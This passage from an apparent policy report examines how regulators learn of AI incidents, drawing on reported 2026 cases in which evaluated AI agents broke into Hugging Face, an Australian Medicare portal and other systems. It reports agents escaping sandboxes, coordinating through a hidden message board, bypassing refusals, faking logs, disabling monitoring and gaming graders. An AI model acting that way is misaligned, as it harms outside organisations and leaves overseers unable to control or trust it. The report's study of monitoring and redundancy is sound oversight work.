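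The EU's channel is open to more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. They can stay anonymous and still answer officials' questions through a secure inbox, which makes a vague tip easier to investigate. The Commission launched the tool in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation was due to begin only in August 2026, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. It says US-based employees may also qualify for protection from the US securities regulator, but only through a separate procedure.

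New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. A federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

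Little is known about how often people use these channels. California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no figures. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since employees may have seen nothing wrong, may not know the channel exists, or may be afraid to speak, as some at OpenAI were after the October dismissals.

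Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and an anonymous portal may attract impostors. Officials can ask for a detail that only an insider would know, such as the exact time of a dismissed alert. They can then request a whole month of alerts from the developer, so that the request doesn't reveal which alert the source reported.

### How the two public databases work

Press reports reach regulators both individually and through databases that collect them. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, most of them news articles. Its editors decide whether each report describes a new incident, belongs with an existing entry or falls outside the database's definition of an incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had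 submitted a single report and that the most active ones were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its material automatically from news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The software then classifies the individual articles and gives the event their most common label. Finally, another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether they belong together. The OECD does not independently verify the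 articles.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. The two sources count incidents differently, so the sixfold difference in incidents does not measure how many more harmful events the monitor captures. The AI Incident Database includes near misses among its incidents, while the OECD lists potential harms separately as hazards. The OECD's software collects articles about an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed months after a death may appear as a second incident. The monitor also picks up general articles about trends.

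Human editors avoid some duplicates but must decide what counts as a single incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or create an entry for every family.

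Mengesha and colleagues' search for cases of chatbot-related self-harm shows the effect of these choices. For 2025, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matching entries and the smaller AI Incident Database returned 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD results, three individual cases remained, compared with six in the AI Incident Database.

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found a similar gap for harm to workers, with 600 US incidents in the OECD's monitor but only 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monitor's software had marked 35% of the 600 as future threats, whereas Ledford had excluded speculative harms from the 57.

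Even a consistent count is a poor measure of risk unless it accounts for how much people use the technology. Reported crashes involving self-driving cars in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

### Which incidents make the news

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass before it enters either database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell others, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Small disadvantages at each stage compound. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each stage has about a 53% chance of being recorded, compared with 1.6% if the chance at each stage is 50%.

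A shocking answer from a famous American chatbot easily clears most of these hurdles because the harm is visible, the company's name attracts readers and the coverage is in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so journalists may never discover the pattern. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation tools to find foreign stories, and the OECD ranks outlets within their own countries to improve geographical balance, but these measures help only if somebody has published a story.

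Widespread coverage can also make an account seem corroborated when it isn't. When a developer announces an incident, forty newspapers may rewrite the same post. The OECD's software could then classify the event by the majority view of those articles, even though they all rely on the company's account. A regulator should count them as one source unless a reporter has added something new, such as an interview with the victim or a court document.

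Company statements can even determine the totals that researchers derive from an outside database. Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate how many cases of chatbot-related self-harm the AI Incident Database described for 2025, and got a range of 10,014 to 110,025. Almost all of these cases came from two entries, one of which relied on OpenAI's statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A regulator therefore could not use this total as a fully independent check on OpenAI's figures.

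## Who noticed the incidents of 2026 first

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These cases offer a first look at how well the monitoring sources perform, although the best-documented ones occurred during training or evaluation rather than public use. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Nobody noticed a June intrusion into an Australian government website until OpenAI searched its old records in August.

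### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, but it ran in the test with reduced safeguards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced that 15 states were seeking answers, says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. That doesn't fit OpenAI's account.

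OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw cases of unauthorized internet access. The earlier episodes that month occurred during training runs. The technical report does not describe what the team did in response.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity brought down an internal software server, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by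 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

Hugging Face dated the intruder's first recovered action to 9 July and its entry into production systems to 11 July, according to Dubach's blog post summarising the company's reconstruction. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell the intruder was an AI agent but not which model powered it.

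OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received another alert, about activity inside its own network that, by its account, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators knew an intruder had taken them. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

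The two companies had collected their records separately, so the match between them strongly corroborated both. Each also contributed its own facts. OpenAI counted four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded. Hugging Face established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

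In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert of 19 July. In both versions, Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Even by OpenAI's account, its telemetry did not flag the attack on Hugging Face, and the company found the connection while looking into something else. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but the report doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name.

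The agents affected two outside parties besides Hugging Face. They used an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI's report presents both as findings of its own investigation. Of the three outside parties, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed anything at the time.

### What outside investigators added

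METR and Redwood Research could explain the attack but not detect it, because they examined the agents' behaviour only afterwards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The difference affects the remedy, since better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents from studying the scorer. A regulator with only OpenAI's report would not have known that the agents' motive was in dispute.

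The investigations also affect how far anyone can trust the logs. METR found that the agents had faked parts of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. It found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated graders. But OpenAI was judging the integrity of its own records, and a successful attempt would be harder to observe.

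A later disclosure is more concerning. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed, though only inside the company, were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is unusual because the government released its side of the correspondence, almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these documents. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal gives researchers aggregate statistics about it.

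Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into the Medicare web portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which was the date in San Francisco at the time. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Accounts differ on what the agent was for. OpenAI says the intrusion happened "during an internal evaluation" in which its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's first article says OpenAI was researching spending on medicine. The agent was in internal deployment if employees wanted the answer for their own work, and under evaluation if they were testing whether it could find the answer. No account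 suggests that a customer was using it. OpenAI's description is more specific, but only the company's records can show whether the agent was deployed or under evaluation.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company had begun searching past runs for misaligned behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, so Hugging Face's alarm in July may have helped uncover a separate incident that the Australian victim had never noticed.

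OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion on 19 September, three months after it happened.

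OpenAI said it spent the gap between August and September "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". His deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

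The agency also wanted some control over disclosure. On 18 September, a minister's adviser asked whether OpenAI was going to publicise the incident. The agency's chief information security officer later replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He may have had good reasons, since his team was still checking its logs. But a public body that suffers an intrusion, like a company, can delay when others learn about it.

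The government's account of the agent's other contacts may be incomplete. Marles said the agent's visits to three other official websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have meant that the agent obtained only public information there. Under a definition that includes near misses, the failed attempt would still count as an incident.

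### What Australia's Rapid Review recommended

The government ordered a Rapid Review of the case and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. HeadTopics reports that these include a new AI safety regulator that could test models independently and impose penalties, and a requirement to report AI-caused breaches and other harms by a fixed deadline. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. The government has not settled the deadline, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

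Until such a law exists, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose these intrusions. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI found the incident and at least 29 passed after. If the law had required notice within 48 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August at the latest. But the agent's access would still have gone unnoticed for most of the 83 days, and a deadline would not have made the agency read its inbox sooner.

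After the prime minister had discussed the intrusion at a press conference, the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI's September training run

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April, so up to four months may have passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. Meta's system entered an outside firm's network during security testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that both companies say they found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. It is unclear whether any of the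 victims noticed first.

Another escape happened at OpenAI on 20 September, this time during a training run. California's complaint alleges that an agent based on an internal research model left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but no automatic control stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. By 25 September the company had published an account of the incident and announced a broad pause in work with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

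Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had set itself a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged concerning activity. If the staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expected them to pause the work. If the complaint is accurate, the September run lasted about two hours, twice as long as those two periods combined.

In the table below, "first" marks the source that detected the incident before any other, and "later" marks a source that learned of it or confirmed it afterwards. "Silent" marks a source that provided no information, and "unknown" means that public accounts don't make clear which of these applies. Developer telemetry includes what staff observed in their own systems.

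| Incident and status | Developer telemetry | Mandated report | Audit | Victim | Press | Government | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' forbidden internet access, May; mainly training | First | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Later | Roughly the same day | Up to 92 days, to the public |
| Hugging Face, July; evaluation | Later | Silent | Later | First | Later | Later | Up to 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | 3 days from the cut-off to the victim's announcement; OpenAI told the victim the same day |
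| Medicare portal, June; evaluation, by OpenAI's account | First | Silent | Unknown | Later | Later | Later | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days, to the victim |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April; evaluation | First, by the company's account | Silent | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta's breach; security testing | First, by the company's account | Silent | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
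| OpenAI's escape of 20 September; training | First | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Later | Later | Minutes | Up to 5 days, to the public |

Mandated reports contributed nothing in the four cases where their role is known. Australia did not require such reports, and the other incidents fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Auditors were not the first to notice any incident in the table, but the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September had not started work when these incidents happened.

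The table probably understates what independent researchers find. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that OpenAI and other companies disclosed some escapes only after outside researchers found them, and often weeks or months late.

### Unseen or ignored

An incident can go unaddressed because no source detected it, or because a source detected it and nobody acted. Adding sources helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if the additional information reaches someone who is willing and able to intervene.

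The Hugging Face attack mostly fits the second explanation. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and received security alerts 14 and 6 days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

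In the 5 July case, responders opened an incident, repaired the server and warned the software's maker within a day. But they treated the problem as a software flaw, when the greater danger was that many agents were working together to get around their restrictions. After the repair, the agents found another flaw.

A regulator might have seen that pattern if it had received the alerts, but the timing would have been tight. If a law had required OpenAI to report any loss of control over internal agents within 15 days, counting from 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day the evaluations resumed, leaving officials four days to ask why they had resumed. A law that covered only intrusions into other organisations' systems would probably not have applied to what responders knew on 5 July, because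 the compromised server was OpenAI's own.

OpenAI says that the monitor it has since installed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company tested it knowing what to look for. OpenAI had also already let one flagged run continue, so it might not have acted on an earlier alert. It now requires staff to pause a run unless they can show the alert is false, and this rule is arguably as important as the monitor.

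The Medicare intrusion fits the first explanation until August. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Services Australia saw it as it happened, even though the portal had refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. But OpenAI must have had a record, because its review found the intrusion eight weeks later. Services Australia also had logs, which its staff used in September to check OpenAI's description. Both had evidence that nobody was examining. In this situation, a regulator needs someone to search existing records more than it needs another set of logs.

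From 12 August, the second explanation fits better. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before warning the victim, and the warning then went unread in the agency's inbox. A direct contact between the developer and a national authority would have required very few resources and could have removed most of the delay inside the government.

It is less clear that acting on the May warning would also have prevented the Medicare intrusion. In May, the staff had noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The Medicare agent's task was to find information online, so blocking forbidden internet access might not have affected it. OpenAI would have had to recognise the broader problem that its agents did not accept refusals.

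### Twenty-seven incidents or more than eighty

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by that date but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested these allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was targeting one company for a problem all the major AI labs have found. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. In his published replies, he does not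 explain the difference between the two numbers.

If both counts use the same definition, the public had heard of at most a third of the incidents, but they probably don't. In the passage that NPR quotes, OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Attorney General Rob Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", and his office of "at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that reaches a forbidden website has escaped its developer's control but may not have attacked anyone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

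The two counts may also group events differently. In July, hundreds of agents in many separate runs took part in what everyone calls one incident. If the 27 published incidents covered an average of three losses of control each, they would account for 81, and OpenAI would have left out almost nothing. It is equally possible that the company published 27 single events and withheld more than 50. Press accounts of the complaint give no shared definition that would show which is true.

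Timing could explain some of the gap. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework under which it would disclose misaligned behaviour "even when significance is uncertain". Australian officials understood from press reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Cases that need longer investigations could therefore appear in a confidential count well before they appear in public. OpenAI also decides when a case is ready, so it could delay disclosing an embarrassing one.

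A list of the 80 cases, with a date, a short description and any affected organisation, would resolve most of this, but the state says it does not have one. According to The Vanguard, the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and the complaint describes the company's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* also reports Bonta's claim that the company failed to provide details on dozens of incidents. If the state is right, it has so far used its legal powers to obtain a total but not the facts needed to check it.

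### Why these cases give no detection rates

Developers were first to notice five of the incidents in the table, and a victim was first to notice one. But the table includes only incidents that were noticed and made public, so it can't show what share of all incidents either group detects. The same six rows could have come from a year with ten incidents or a year with a thousand. An intrusion that both the developer and the victim missed would not appear in the table.

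A victim was the first to notice in one of the six cases. Even if those six were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4% and 64%. But the sample is far from random. Four of the rows concern OpenAI, which searched billions of old runs after a highly publicised attack and faced investigators who asked about the results. A competitor that had never looked would have no rows. The cases are also not independent, since the Hugging Face attack helped prompt the search that found the Medicare intrusion.

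A rate from these cases also would not apply to products in public use. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on its employees' coding agents, not on research runs. The Hugging Face test also ran without the filters and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

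## Why several sources can miss the same incident

A regulator that receives a developer's usage statistics, its incident reports and the findings of an outside audit may have only one independent source, because all three can depend on the developer's log. In the backup case, if the log lacks the session in which the agent opened another company's storage, the statistics don't count it, the developer has nothing to report, and the auditor draws a sample that cannot contain it. The regulator would then have three documents that agree with one another but omit the intrusion.

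### From each source to its record

A regulator can find such dependencies by tracing each source back to the record it starts from and the party that holds that record. The table does this for the backup case, assuming the developer's log lacks the session.

| Source | Record it starts from | Who holds the record | What it can still deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry summary | Usage logs and alerts | Developer | Nothing about the session |
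| Mandated report | Usually the same logs | Developer | A report, if an outsider alerts the developer |
| Audit inside the company | Logs, documents, interviews | Mostly the developer | Perhaps a sign that records are missing |
| Outside tests of the released model | The tester's own results | Tester | Evidence that the agent could do this, but not that it did |
| Victim's report | Access logs, losses | Storage company | The time and address of the login |
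| Customer's report | Server logs | Software firm | The agent's commands, if the firm kept them |
| Employee's disclosure | Internal messages, memory | Employee and developer | Nothing, unless a colleague had noticed the session |
| Press report | Interviews, documents, company statements | Whoever supplied them | What the victim or the customer tells a reporter |
| Public database | Mostly press reports | Publishers | The same as the press |

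The first three sources miss the same incidents partly because of how monitoring rules are designed. Sidhu and colleagues found that major regulations and standards give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that build, supply or use an AI system, and that these organisations work from the operational data they have.

Outside auditors can avoid relying on the developer's log, but they then see less detail. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Gaps in the log do not affect these assessments, but the assessments also cannot show what any customer's agent did. Auditors who examine a company's records more deeply learn more about incidents, but they also depend more on those records unless they can check them against something else.

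The four layers of control in the White House Accord could have the same weakness. If each layer mainly reviews the work of the one before it, all four will miss an event that the company's own monitoring never recorded.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on what the regulator wants to know. In the backup case, the storage company's report is independent of the developer's log for detecting the intrusion, but usually not for identifying the model.

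### What the sources can have in common

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into cascading failures, in which one failure induces another, and failures with a common external cause. Missing data usually causes a cascading failure, because a gap in one log spreads to every statistic, report and audit that uses it. OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company could disable its monitoring. That fault could cascade, because the agents' next actions might have been missing from every source that relied on the monitoring.

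Sources that share a definition can all leave out the same event, even if their records are complete. A developer, an auditor and a state official who apply the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 could all examine the Hugging Face intrusion and decide that it doesn't count. Legislators sometimes remove differences between definitions that might have helped. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before the state adopted California's definition. Even with different definitions, though, sources could still miss the same intrusion, because thresholds based on severe harm tend to exclude one that hurts nobody.

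The OECD uses the same harm-based definition of an incident for its public monitor and for a common reporting framework that it wants to serve as a global benchmark. If governments adopt the framework, their official reports will distinguish incidents from near misses by the same definition as the monitor, which researchers might use to check those reports.

Two systems that run the same software can fail on the same input. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup ran the same software and shut down milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up. A regulator that saved money by borrowing a developer's misuse classifier would risk a similar failure. The backup agent's session, for example, would pass the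 regulator's check for the same reason it passed the developer's.

One source holder's incentives can affect several sources, even when those sources use separate records and software. A developer that wants to delay bad news can choose which statistics to publish, decide that an event falls below the reporting threshold and limit what auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Requiring separate source holders reduces this risk, but different holders can still share an incentive to keep quiet. If a runaway agent breaks into a company, the company may want to hide its weak security as much as the developer wants to hide the agent's behavior.

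People monitoring a model can also miss an incident because each assumes that someone else will catch it. An auditor may skip sessions that the developer's classifier did not flag, while the developer's staff expect the auditor to find whatever they overlooked.

Finally, independent sources may all send their reports to the same staff. Downer points out that a redundant system needs some way to recognise a failure and switch to the backup, and that this can fail too. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, one of the plane's two engines failed, and the pilot shut down the working one because the crew didn't know which was which. An AI regulator needs staff who can see that a victim's complaint and a developer's notice concern the same event. If they file the two separately, or leave both unread, the regulator gains little from having two sources.

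A rarely used backup can stop working without anyone noticing. Downer cites the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a second slide that the system seldom used. In 1995 the US aviation regulator objected that the second slide could fail silently and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. A whistleblower portal that receives no messages for a year may have failed unnoticed too. Officials can check by sending a test message and seeing whether anyone answers.

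### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a backup loses to shared causes. Let q be the share of incidents that each source misses, and let β be the fraction of those misses that have a cause common to all the sources. The shared cause then makes every source miss βq of the incidents. Each source misses a further (1−β)q for reasons of its own, and the model treats these remaining misses as independent. For two sources, the share that both miss is approximately

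βq + ((1−β)q)²

If each source misses 20% of incidents (q) and 25% of those misses are shared (β), the shared misses make up 0.25 × 20%, or 5%, of incidents. Each source misses another 15% independently, so both miss the same incident by chance in 15% × 15%, or 2.25%, of cases. Together, the two sources miss 7.25% of incidents, compared with 4% if all their misses were independent. For three sources, the 15% is cubed instead of squared.

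| Number of sources | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if β is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.25% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

If sources miss incidents independently, each new source catches four-fifths of the incidents that the others missed. But when a shared cause hides 5% of incidents from every source, the share missed can never fall below 5%, however many sources the regulator adds. In that case, the third source lowers the share by almost two percentage points, and the fourth by only about 0.3.

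Reducing the shared cause can help as much as adding a source. If a regulator kept two sources but cut β from 25% to 10%, for example by giving one of them its own copy of the logs, they would together miss about 5.2% of incidents, slightly fewer than three sources would miss with β at 25%.

The model assumes that the shared cause makes every source in the group miss the incident, so it fits the three sources that rely on the developer's log better than it fits a mix of insiders and outsiders. If a regulator with those three sources adds victims' reports, which miss 60% of incidents but are independent of the other sources, the share of incidents that every source misses falls from 5.3% to 3.2%. A fourth source based on the developer's log would miss just 20% of incidents by itself, but adding it instead would reduce that share only to 5.1%.

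The formula is approximate because it lets a source miss an incident for a shared reason and a private reason at once. A stricter calculation that keeps each source's miss rate at exactly 20% gives 7.4% for two sources instead of 7.25%. The uncertainty about β matters far more, because the values here are illustrative and regulators have no established figure for AI monitoring. Aerospace engineers, who have few launches to learn from, have borrowed common-cause estimates from nuclear power plants. AI regulators have no comparably close industry to borrow from, so they should try several values of β and see whether their decision changes.

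### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Sources can miss the same incident even when they share no log, software or owner, because some problems are hard for everyone. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, a software engineering method in which several teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer is used. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

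Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether 27 separately written programs would fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote the other eighteen. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification, which researchers had already corrected in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

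The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some pairs of programs offered almost no protection. One Irvine program failed on all 323 of the cases that one Virginia program failed on. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common. Other pairs never failed together, so an average across all the programs would have hidden the worst pairs.

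About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one shared fault, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. In another, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding produced wrong answers in borderline cases. The students who wrote the programs also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

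Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done and claimed. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that where software must almost never fail, no practical experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

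A regulator can learn of an incident from a single source, which gives AI monitoring one advantage over a voting system, where a correct program loses if most of the others make the same mistake. But the experiment's main lesson still applies, because sources that work separately can make the same mistake. In the backup case, a developer's reviewer, an auditor and a government analyst could each work from a separate copy of the log, under different managers, and all mistake the session for routine maintenance because none of them would know who owned the storage. Butler and Finelli's objection also applies to the rarest and most severe incidents, because a regulator will never see enough of them to establish that its sources miss different ones.

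### When every reviewer uses a language model

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in writing many versions of the same program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) connects this work to Knight and Leveson's result. Monitoring raises the same problem more directly. A developer, its auditor and a regulator cannot read millions of sessions, so all three may use language models to choose which ones people should review.

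Research on language models gives some reason to expect their mistakes to coincide. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

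*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities improved. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. This is a problem for any developer that uses one of its models to monitor another.

Both studies tested models older than those now in use, mostly on questions with known answers. A monitor reading an agent's commands has a different task, so the 60% figure cannot be used to estimate β. The figure also measures whether two models give the same wrong answer, but a monitor usually chooses only between "suspicious" and "harmless". For monitoring, a more useful figure is how often one model labels an incident harmless when another has already done so.

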